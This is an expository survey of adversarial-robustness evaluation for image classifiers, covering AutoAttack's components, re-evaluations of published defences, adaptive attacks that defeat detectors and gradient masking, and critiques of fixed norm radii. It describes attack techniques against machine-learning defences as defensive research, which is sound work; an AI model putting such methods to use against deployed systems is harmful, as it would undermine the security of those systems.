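FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and succeeds if that perturbation is within the radius. At each iteration, it treats the network as linear near the current point and estimates where the boundary between the correct class and the target class lies. It then moves towards that boundary while staying as close as it can to the original image. In the four-pixel example, FAB would find the boundary, at an l-infinity distance of 5, in one step. A deep network is not linear, so FAB repeats the estimate. It uses the gradients of the logits, so it still works when predictions are very confident. The untargeted version needs a gradient for every class, which takes too much time and memory with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore runs FAB against nine target classes.

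Square Attack changes a random square of the image, runs the model, and keeps the change if the loss improves, so it needs no gradients. The squares shrink as the search continues. Croce and Hein (2020) set the limit at 5,000 queries per image in *AutoAttack*, the documentation for their code. Square Attack can defeat the toy classifier that rounds each pixel to the nearest ten, even though that classifier's gradient is zero. With a radius of 8, brightening the first left pixel from 130 to 138 raises the result from 20 to 30, so the attack discards that change. Darkening the pixel to 122 lowers the result to 10, so the attack keeps that change. Darkening the second left pixel from 120 to 112 then lowers the result to 0, and the classifier outputs "dog".

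### What each attack contributes

Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately on every test image. The table gives five of their CIFAR-10 results, which show how differently the attacks can perform. Accuracies are in percent, at a radius of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled images to adversarial training. Atzmon's network is the one with the vanishing gradients. Pang and colleagues used a different loss and no adversarial training. Chan and colleagues trained their network to have gradients that resemble natural images. Xiao and colleagues used k-winners-take-all, a layer that keeps only its largest values.

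| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

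On Carmon's network, which is typical of adversarial training, the other three attacks together defeat only one image out of 10,000 that the targeted DLR attack misses. On Pang's network, the cross-entropy attack alone would have given a robust accuracy of 89.48% for a model with no robustness at all. FAB fails on every image for Xiao's network, and Square Attack is the weakest of the four on Chan's.

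Across all 49 models, the targeted DLR attack was at most 12 points behind the best single attack, while FAB was up to 59 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 and APGD with cross-entropy up to 89. Square Attack did best on MNIST. On Mądry's MNIST network, it left 88.56% of images correctly classified, compared with 90.57% for either version of APGD.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

The 49 models were part of a test of more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of which had appeared at leading conferences. Croce and Hein used the original weights where they could get them and retrained the other models with the authors' code. They did not adapt AutoAttack to any of the 49, all of which were deterministic.

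AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 models. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The exception was a network with a reported accuracy of 52.81%, for which AutoAttack found 52.84%. Its developers had tested it with 180 restarts of a PGD variant, at 200 iterations each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

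Some of the reductions substantially changed the ranking. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the two with the highest reported accuracies, 68.7% and 66.9%, scored 36.45% and 26.93% under AutoAttack. They fell to 17th and 22nd place, well below Mądry's network at 44.04%. Carmon's network took first place with 59.53%, only three points below its reported score.

Croce and Hein also tested randomised models with a version of AutoAttack that averaged each gradient over 20 draws. This version lowered the reported accuracy in all nine evaluations, and by more than 10 points in seven.

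Some of the smaller drops may have occurred because certain papers had reported results on only part of the test set, but this cannot explain drops of 30 points. A more serious limitation is that Croce and Hein chose the targeted attacks after comparing them with the untargeted ones on largely the same models, so these results are not an independent test of the final version. However, their documentation lists other models, including one from Jin and Rinard whose robust accuracy fell from a reported 71.22% to 1.35%.

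The re-evaluation shows that AutoAttack was usually better than the tests researchers had chosen for their own defences, but not that AutoAttack finds the true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test for new defences. Later attacks, including some found by automated search, have lowered certain scores further.

### Running time and shortened tests

Croce and colleagues also timed AutoAttack on the four models from their repeatability test, using one V100 graphics card:

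| Dataset and norm | Network | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation over four seeds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | WideResNet-28-10 | 62.82% | 0.016 | 11.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.80% | 0.000 | 15.1 hours |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | WideResNet-34-10 | 28.84% | 0.018 | 6.6 hours |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | ResNet-18 | 25.31% | 0.010 | 1.6 hours |

More robust models take longer to test because the early attacks fail on more images, which must then go through the later attacks. The ImageNet run was short partly because the network was small and the test used only 5,000 images.

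Most of this time goes to attacks that rarely change the score of an adversarially trained model. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is more?* (2025), ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and added one attack at a time. For a WideResNet-28-10 under l-infinity attack, the results were:

| Attacks | Images misclassified | Model passes per image | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 74 seconds |
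| + APGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 556 seconds |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 1,258 seconds |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 2,449 seconds |

FAB and Square Attack took 77% of the time but defeated no additional images. Square Attack was so slow here because it used all 5,000 queries on each of the 678 images that reached it. Results were similar on two other robust models, where FAB or Square Attack defeated at most two more images in 1,000.

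Melis and colleagues conclude that the last two attacks, FAB and Square Attack, are not worth running on models that do not mask their gradients. But an evaluator usually does not know in advance whether a new model masks its gradients. On a fourth network, which did, Square Attack raised the share of misclassified images by about ten percentage points. FAB added nothing on that network either, so there is a stronger case for dropping FAB than for dropping Square Attack.

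Extending AutoAttack seems to bring little benefit on ordinary robust models. A longer version, AutoAttack+, adds untargeted DLR and FAB attacks and runs each untargeted gradient attack five times. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tried it on an ImageNet transformer with 51.58% robust accuracy. AutoAttack+ took more than five times as much computation and raised the attack's success rate by 0.08 percentage points. Doubling the iterations of the gradient attacks to 200 added 0.02 points.

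Some researchers shorten the test instead. Because of limited computing resources, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) left out FAB, cut the attack from 100 steps to 40, and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Wang took the first two changes from the code of Bartoldson and colleagues, whose network leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table. The resulting scores were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's.

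Wang attributes the difference to borderline images that survive the shorter attack. The smaller test set could also contribute, since a score on 2,500 random images typically differs by about 0.8 points from the score on all 10,000. Comparisons within the paper are still fair because Wang tested the original models the same way. But a half-point difference is too large to ignore when comparing such a score with the leaderboard, where the gap between two ranks can be much smaller.

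### When Square Attack beats the gradient attacks

Xiao's k-winners-take-all network exposed a weakness in AutoAttack. Each k-winners-take-all layer keeps its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can alter which values are largest, making the output jump. The network meets RobustBench's admission rules because its gradients are generally not zero. But a gradient describes the output only up to the next jump, and an attack step may go far past that point.

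Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and more than 10 percentage points of the drop came from Square Attack, a black-box attack that ran after the gradient attacks. When a black-box attack succeeds where gradient attacks failed, it is a common sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

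Because of this case, they added a warning to AutoAttack. It appears when Square Attack, run after the gradient attacks, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images on CIFAR-10 or 10 on RobustBench's ImageNet set). The maintainers then try further attacks on the model. In 2021, Xiao's network was the only entry with this warning. The software also warns users when a model appears to break the admission rules, for example by giving random outputs.

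The warning does not show how far a score is from the truth. For Xiao's network, an additional attack revealed a gap of at least 11 points. The warning also depends on Square Attack succeeding where the gradient attacks fail, so a defence that stops all four attacks gets a high score and no warning.

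## The case for a new attack on every defence

No test fixed in advance can show that a defence works, according to Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr, Wieland Brendel, Aleksander Mądry and Anish Athalye, who between them broke or built many of the best-known defences.

Their argument starts from the premise that a real attacker would study the defence first. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is final, using everything known about how the defence works and limited only by the threat model. AutoAttack, by contrast, came before most of the defences it now tests. A developer can also run it after every design change, keep the changes that raise the score, and end up with a defence tuned to AutoAttack. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a held-out test set, which a developer should not use while building the model.

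However many attacks a defence survives, another may still succeed and refute the claim that it is robust. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who spends as long as it takes to find the best attack. Under this assumption, a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

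### Seven of nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested this view on nine papers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine argued for white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. It comes in three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step with no useful slope or causes numerical errors.
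- Stochastic gradients change with the random choices that the defence makes for each input.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.8, about two ten-billionths of it remains.

The attacker handles the first kind with the smooth substitute and the second by averaging over random draws, both of which RobustBench considers too hard to standardise. For the third, the attacker searches only among images that the long computation would leave unchanged, and so can skip that computation when calculating the gradient.

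Six of the seven defences failed completely. Four of them show how far the original tests were off:

| Defence | Kind of gradient | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding a picture from clean patches | Shattered, some also stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
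| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more probable ones | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

The resizing defence paper considered an attack that averages over many random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The PixelDefend paper ruled out an attack on the whole system because of vanishing gradients. Athalye and colleagues treated PixelDefend's purification step as if it did nothing when they computed the gradient, and the attack worked.

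The new attack only partly broke the seventh defence, Defense-GAN, succeeding on 45% of images. The two papers that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up. Adversarial training combined with thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 80%, but this fell to 30% under attack, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone.

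### Thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020

After this, the share of new defences with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS to see whether the better tests had led to better defences. All thirteen were much weaker than their papers had reported. The developers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

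Most of these papers included adaptive attacks, though Tramèr and colleagues note in their case studies that three did not. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

A defence could count as broken and still classify many inputs correctly. Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images before classifying it, fell from about 57% accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the blending. Another defence, which used adversarially trained detectors as a classifier, fell from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this one to survive because its developers seemed to have done everything right. But the developers' own attack used a loss that could rise without bringing the attack any closer to success.

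### Averaging the gradient of a network that jumps

One of the thirteen was k-winners-take-all, the defence whose jumps in output also exposed the weakness in AutoAttack. Its developers intended the jumps to make gradients useless and reported 50.0% accuracy at a radius of 8/255 for an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then plotted the model's output around a clean image. The output stayed roughly level, jumped, and stayed level again, all within changes of 0.1% to the input. A single PGD step crosses many of these jumps.

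The successful attack kept the usual cross-entropy loss but replaced the gradient at one point with an average over a neighbourhood as wide as the radius:

$$g(x)\;\propto\;\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\Big[\nabla_x L\big(f(x+\delta_j),y\big)+\nabla_x L\big(f(x-\delta_j),y\big)\Big]$$

Each $\delta_j$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, and $M$ is 20,000. The jumps largely cancel in the average, which leaves the overall trend. After 100 steps in this direction, the network's accuracy was 0.16%.

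The same architecture reaches more than 40% with adversarial training but without the new layer, so the layer had removed nearly all of the benefit. Adversarial training works only if the attack used in training finds strong examples, and PGD cannot find them on this network.

The attack takes two million gradient computations per image, while AutoAttack needed 6,683 model passes per image in the timing test by Melis and colleagues.

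### Changing the loss to pass a detector

The second case is a defence called The Odds are Odd, which tries to recognise adversarial examples and reject them. It rests on the idea that a network's answer to a normal image barely changes under random noise, while its answer to an adversarial example changes a lot. Let $z_y$ be the logit of the predicted class and $z_i$ the logit of another class. The detector measures how much the predicted class's lead shrinks when it adds noise δ:

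$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x)=\big[z_y(x)-z_i(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z_y(x+\delta)-z_i(x+\delta)\big]$$

It rejects the image if the lead shrinks by more than a set threshold. Some invented numbers, with a threshold of 2, show why standard attacks get caught:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Shrinkage | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal photograph | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | No |
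| PGD example | 30 | 12 | 18 | Yes |
| Example with the smallest possible change | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Example that imitates a normal photograph | 6 | 5 | 1 | No |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the answer is already wrong, so the network becomes far more confident than it would be on a normal image. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just across the boundary, where a little noise restores the correct answer. The original evaluation included an adaptive attack, PGD with its gradient averaged over the noise. Averaging makes the wrong answer more stable, but the attack still pushes confidence to an extreme, and the detector caught a reported 71.4% of the examples at a radius of 8/255.

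Tramèr and colleagues changed what the attack aims for. They took a normal image $x_t$ from another class and looked for an allowed change that would give the altered image $x'$ the same logits:

$$\min_{x'}\;\big\|z(x')-z(x_t)\big\|_2^2$$

The classifier got every example wrong, and the detector caught 17% of them, or 10% in a version that used ten sources of noise. When this new loss was also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. Its false-alarm rate was higher than that, so it rejected normal photographs more often than adversarial ones.

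AutoAttack could not have produced this result, because it cannot handle a model that may refuse to answer. RobustBench would also have excluded the defence for its randomness.

### Do thirteen cases show that nobody can automate the attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. But they chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, and kept only one when they expected two to fail in the same way. A sample picked for variety tends to need a variety of attacks, even if most new defences fail in a few familiar ways.

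Some of the thirteen defences also took little ingenuity to break. One was an ensemble of networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes. Tripling the attack's step size cut its reported accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running PGD for 250 iterations reduced it to 10%, and three runs per image reduced it to 7%. A second published attack, repeated a few times, reduced it to zero. AutoAttack already adjusts the step size and combines different attacks automatically.

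Four of the thirteen defences also appear in the AutoAttack study by Croce and Hein, which allows a rough comparison:

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 0.16% |
| Pang's network with a different loss | 0.00% | under 0.5% |
| Ensemble trained to disagree | 0.00% | 0% |
| ME-Net, which drops random pixels and fills them in | 18.2% | 15% |
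| ME-Net with adversarial training | 26.3% | 32% |

The two groups did not always test the same network or radius. For k-winners-take-all, Croce and Hein used a DenseNet instead of a ResNet-18, and for the ensemble they allowed changes twice as large. For ME-Net they used the randomised version of AutoAttack and 1,000 images. Tramèr and colleagues say that they completely broke two of the four defences and that AutoAttack broke those two only partly. These figures show a large gap in one case, and AutoAttack found the lower accuracy in the last row.

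Tramèr and colleagues also support this conclusion with a theoretical argument, which they call an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem". For any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. Rounding, for example, stops gradient attacks without making a model robust. This rules out a tool that works on every possible defence, but a leaderboard only needs one that works on the models people submit, and RobustBench's admission rules limit which models those can be.

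Tramèr and colleagues report that they needed no new techniques, only the right combination of well-known ones, and a computer can search through combinations. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) built such a search in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. Their program first tries to make the model easier to attack by removing each layer it can, or by replacing the layer's gradient with a smooth substitute. It then tries combinations of attacks, losses and settings on a few images, and tests the best ones on more. On 10 of 24 defences it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it did about as well or slightly better.

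Yao and colleagues claim to have automated only part of the work. People invented the components, and the program cannot add new ones. Language models can now write attack code themselves. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025), an early test of this ability, found that the models could break 13% to 21% of real defences without help.

The thirteen cases are good evidence that a fixed attack can miss a weakness by a wide margin, and that developers are poor judges of their own defences. They are weak evidence for the "cannot" claim, because it covers all future tools.

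### The 2019 guidelines

A year before the thirteen case studies, Carlini, Athalye, Brendel, Mądry and colleagues published advice on how to run an adaptive evaluation. They want developers who have finished a defence to try as hard as they can to break it, asking why existing attacks might fail on it and how to fix those attacks.

The attacker may know everything except small secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to work out from the model's answers. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input count as such a secret if the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output doesn't count, because an attacker can compare the actual output with the expected one and subtract the difference.

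Most of the advice consists of checks that expose a weak attack. If doubling the number of iterations makes the attack more successful, it had stopped too early. Evaluators should try at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that sees only the predicted class. They should not rely on the attack used in training, because the model may have adapted to it.

Evaluators should also combine attacks image by image, as AutoAttack later did, counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks fool a model on different halves of the test images, its robust accuracy is 0%, although each attack alone would give 50%.

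Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to treat the list as a pass-or-fail test. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and Mądry's adversarially trained networks, among the strongest defences at the time, did not satisfy them all. Carlini and colleagues also ask developers to publish their code and trained weights. Athalye's group had spent five times as long rebuilding the defences for its 2018 study as attacking them.

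### The reply from the other side

The AutoAttack and RobustBench researchers accept most of this as a description of how defences fail, but object that it doesn't give the field a usable measure. Croce and Hein point out that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines overestimated robustness, and blame the lack of a procedure that works without being tuned for each defence.

The thirteen case studies support the view that an adaptive evaluation is only as good as the person who designs it. Most of the developers had tried to attack their own defences adaptively, many of them with the guidelines available, and reviewers at leading conferences had accepted the results. The person designing an adaptive evaluation usually wants the defence to survive, whereas AutoAttack gives the same result whatever the person running it hopes for.

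Computing time is another problem. Even Tramèr's group, who are among the most experienced attackers in the field, had to stop early on some defences. They ran only 50 PGD steps against mixup inference and did no further experiments, because the blending made each step slow. They expected that more steps or repeats would have lowered accuracy below 43.9%. For one variant of ME-Net, adversarial training would have taken about ten years of processor time, so they left that combination out.

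These differences in effort make adaptive results hard to rank. The 43.9% for mixup inference comes from a short attack, and the 0.16% for k-winners-take-all from two million gradients per image. Both results refute the original claims, but a table that ordered defences by them would partly reflect how much effort went into each attack. In the first version of their paper, Croce and colleagues give one reason for a standard benchmark as the difficulty of comparing results when evaluators customise adaptive attacks so heavily.

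Part of this objection is now weaker because there is a standard way to check an adaptive evaluation. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test of the attack. The evaluator replaces the model's last layer with a two-class version, built to guarantee that an adversarial example exists within the radius, and runs the same attack on it. If the attack cannot find an example there, its failure on the original model is little evidence of robustness. The attacks used to evaluate eleven of thirteen published defences (a set that partly overlaps with Tramèr's) failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and stronger attacks then broke the other two. The test can reveal a careless evaluation, but passing it does not make the results of different evaluations comparable.

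### A standard attack first, then adaptive ones

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Croce and Hein do not present AutoAttack as the ultimate attack, and RobustBench states on its project page that measuring robustness to small perturbations generally requires adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues want papers to include a standard attack as a sanity check, since a defence that fails it needs no further study.

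Both groups would therefore have a developer run a fixed attack as a minimum and then add attacks designed for the defence, but they disagree about which result should come first. Tramèr and colleagues would move the standard attack to an appendix and judge the defence on the adaptive attacks alone. Croce and colleagues put the standard test first and use outsiders' stronger attacks to correct its results, because they had seen RobustML fall out of date by relying on outsiders alone.

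## The case against one fixed norm and radius

Researchers who debate standard and adaptive attacks disagree about how to find the most harmful change within a given limit. A third group objects to the limit itself. They argue that real attackers do not care whether a change is smaller than 8/255, so a ranking at that radius reveals little about security. The groups overlap, since Carlini and Tramèr, who argue for adaptive attacks, have also co-written papers on what small norms leave out.

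### Where the radii came from

Croce and colleagues took RobustBench's radii from earlier papers, assuming that the true label stays the same for every image within the radius. For CIFAR-10, the radius of 8/255 goes back at least to Mądry and colleagues, who used it to train and test their 2017 network. They wanted a set of changes that captures which images look alike to people. They chose the l-infinity ball, meaning all images within a given l-infinity distance of the original, because other researchers had recently studied it. They left better measures of similarity to future research.

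Researchers began using a ball for a practical reason. If a person has labelled one photograph, every image close enough to it can be given the same label, so a program can score any number of altered images without more human labelling. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces the measure to an earlier paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who meant the task as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2018 critique.

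The three radii permit quite different changes. The table shows each one applied to a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, although RobustBench uses 4/255 only for the larger ImageNet images.

| Limit | Largest change to one value | Largest equal change to all values | l2 size of that equal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels | 1.74 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 4 levels | 4 levels | 0.87 |
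| l2, 0.5 | 127 levels | 2.3 levels | 0.50 |

An l2 attacker can change only 254 of an image's values by 8 levels each, about one in twelve, while the l-infinity attacker can change all of them by that much. But the l2 attacker can instead move one colour channel of a mid-grey pixel to zero or to its maximum, which the l-infinity attacker cannot do.

Neither norm reliably measures how different two images look to people. Suppose the left half of the image is black, the right half is white, and the boundary moves by one pixel. Few people would notice, but 96 values have changed by 255 levels each. That change is 32 times the l-infinity radius of 8/255, and its l2 norm is 9.8, almost 20 times the l2 radius. Gilmer and colleagues use such one-pixel shifts to argue that many barely visible changes fall outside any small ball. A larger radius would not solve the problem, because the ball would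 then include images that look obviously different from the original.

### Attackers without a radius

Gilmer and colleagues asked what attackers of real systems are free to do, and sorted the answers by how tightly the situation restricts them:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that nobody can detect | None found |
| Any change that preserves the content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter |
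| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam sent as an image, or malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Only the first row, the one without an example, resembles the rules that more than fifty defence papers had used. Many of those papers mentioned an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car ignores it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it is easier, and that a car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

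They also describe an attack in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Mądry's normally trained CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about one clean image in 21, and the adversarially trained version about one in 8, so adversarial training makes this attack easier.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear. Given the accuracies Mądry's group reported for these two networks, the robust one makes fewer errors overall only if attackers supply at least 16% of the images. Gilmer and colleagues report a threshold of 7.1% for another defence. Both calculations assume that attackers stay within the radius.

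Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on part of this. In a separate passage, he argues that a random test set does not represent what a deployed system will face, and that how easily attackers can find and reuse an error matters for security. FGSM examples make up a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet anyone with the model's gradient can produce one in a single step.

To show what the ball leaves out, Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry's MNIST network, which holds up well within its training radius. They altered only the background, leaving each digit and a two-pixel margin around it untouched. Every digit stayed readable, but the network's accuracy was 0%. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six tries to cause an error. Both changes are far larger than the training radius, so they do not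 contradict the network's score, but they show that the score is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who only has to keep the digit legible.

The bird-or-bicycle contest that Brown and colleagues planned in 2018 was meant to test models without any radius. An attacker could submit a new photograph instead of altering an old one. Because a new photograph had no original label, human judges had to agree unanimously on one. Models could decline to answer, but a single confident mistake would break a defence. To stop models from declining everything, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of clean images. A new defence also had to withstand every successful attack previously submitted.

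These rules are closer to the situations in the table above, but they can't produce a leaderboard like RobustBench. Because people had to check the images, each team could submit only ten attacks a day. A defence was either broken or unbroken, so there was no way to rank two broken defences. By that standard, every model in RobustBench is broken, since each one misclassifies some clean images.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

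Researchers can test the assumption behind the radii by showing people the altered images and asking what they see. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* with their own network, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leader at 73.71%. Under AutoAttack, it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including about 630 that it also misclassified without an attack.

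Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 altered images and rated their confidence as low or high. They then classified the unaltered versions. On average they did 25% worse on the altered images, and each did at least 21% worse. The researchers used GPT-4 as a fourth judge, and it got 44% of the altered images right.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated a human score for the whole test set by assuming that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images on which the network had withstood the attack. This gives 90.46%, close to the ceiling of about 90% that their formulas predict for ever larger networks and training sets.

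An altered image counted as valid if two of the four judges classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the judges confidently saw the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had added features of another animal or object. The rest had become too unclear to recognise. Without these 727 images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

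The exact figures are uncertain. All three people belonged to the team, and they saw the images that were hardest for the network, including many that were hard before the attack. But the attack targeted the network, not people, so people might do worse against changes designed to fool them. The corrected score is also slightly too high, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among the network's errors. Even so, the study contradicts the assumption that the true label stays the same everywhere within 8/255.

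The benchmark is still useful, because 1,902 of the network's 2,629 errors were real failures on images that the judges could still recognise. But the problem will grow as models improve, because an attack can change a robust network's answer only by altering features that people also rely on. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images made to fool ordinary networks misled people only when they had to answer quickly, while images made to fool robust networks misled them more easily. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* has a similar example from the bird-or-bicycle images, where attacks on a robust network gave bicycles obvious features of birds. The models at the top of a leaderboard are therefore the most likely to lose points on images that have really changed class. Deleting a fixed list of images would not correct this fairly, because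 AutoAttack produces different altered images for each model.

Models can also make the opposite error, which a leaderboard counts as a success. If a small change turns an image into a different class and the model's answer stays the same, that answer is now wrong, but the benchmark marks it correct because it still uses the old label. Suppose a short stroke within the radius turns a handwritten 1 into a 7. A model with a certificate for that radius is guaranteed to answer "1" for both images.

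In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) produced such images for leading adversarially trained and certified models. Human labellers said that some of the changes altered the class, even though the models were provably robust to them. The usual defences made models worse on these images, since training a model to ignore every change within a radius also teaches it to ignore changes that alter the class. A model can then have higher robust accuracy partly because it is too insensitive. This can happen only where the radius is large enough to reach another class, and the 727 images suggest that for CIFAR-10 it sometimes is.

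### Do the rankings hold for other attacks?

The choice of ball would matter less if robustness within one ball carried over to other kinds of change. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested whether it does, on 100 ImageNet classes with six attacks that were not used in training the models. One uses the l1 norm. The others warp the image, alter its JPEG compression, or add fog, snow or a striped noise pattern. In each case the attacker optimises the distortion against the model, for example by choosing the direction and brightness of the snowflakes.

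An accuracy of 40% may be poor against a weak attack and excellent against a strong one. Kang and colleagues therefore divided each model's accuracy by the best accuracy that adversarial training against that very attack had achieved, using six distortion sizes $\varepsilon_k$:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of the model at }\varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of the specialist at }\varepsilon_k}$$

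A model that averages 30% where the specialists average 60% scores 50. The table gives the results for the same network after ordinary training and after l-infinity adversarial training at six radii:

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | l-infinity score | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
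| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The l-infinity score and the score on unforeseen attacks rise together as the training radius increases to 4/255. Beyond that, a larger radius mostly improves the l-infinity score and reduces robustness to everything else. Among the six robust networks, those trained at 16/255 and 32/255 rank first and second by l-infinity score, but third and fifth on the unforeseen attacks.

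Training with the l2 norm transferred better. The best l2 network scored 50.7 on the unforeseen attacks, and training against both norms at once raised this only to 50.9 while doubling the computation. The undefended network scored 14.0, while specialist networks trained against a particular attack scored above 80 on it, and often above 90. Training for robustness to small-norm perturbations therefore closed roughly half the gap between the undefended network and the specialists.

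*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a leaderboard for CIFAR-10. It covers 16 models and nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for 180 tests per model. Three of the types use the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. The others shift colours, move or warp pixels, alter JPEG compression in two ways, or stay within a limit on LPIPS, a distance that matches human judgements of similarity more closely than a norm does. The leaderboard has the same admission rules as RobustBench.

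Scores are again relative to specialists, in this case small ResNet-18 networks that Dai and colleagues trained against each attack. For a model $h$ and a set $K$ of attacks $P$, they calculate an average and a worst case:

$$\text{average}=100\times\operatorname*{mean}_{P\in K}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}\qquad\text{worst case}=100\times\min_{P\in K}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

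Here $\text{acc}^*(P)$ is the specialist's accuracy. The highest average is 67.76, for a network trained against all three norms with extra data. The highest worst-case score is 3.30, so at least one attack pushes each model's accuracy well below the 10% of random guessing. Warping attacks were the hardest to resist. The highest scores among the 16 models were 38.48 against one kind and 50.35 against the other, from two different models.

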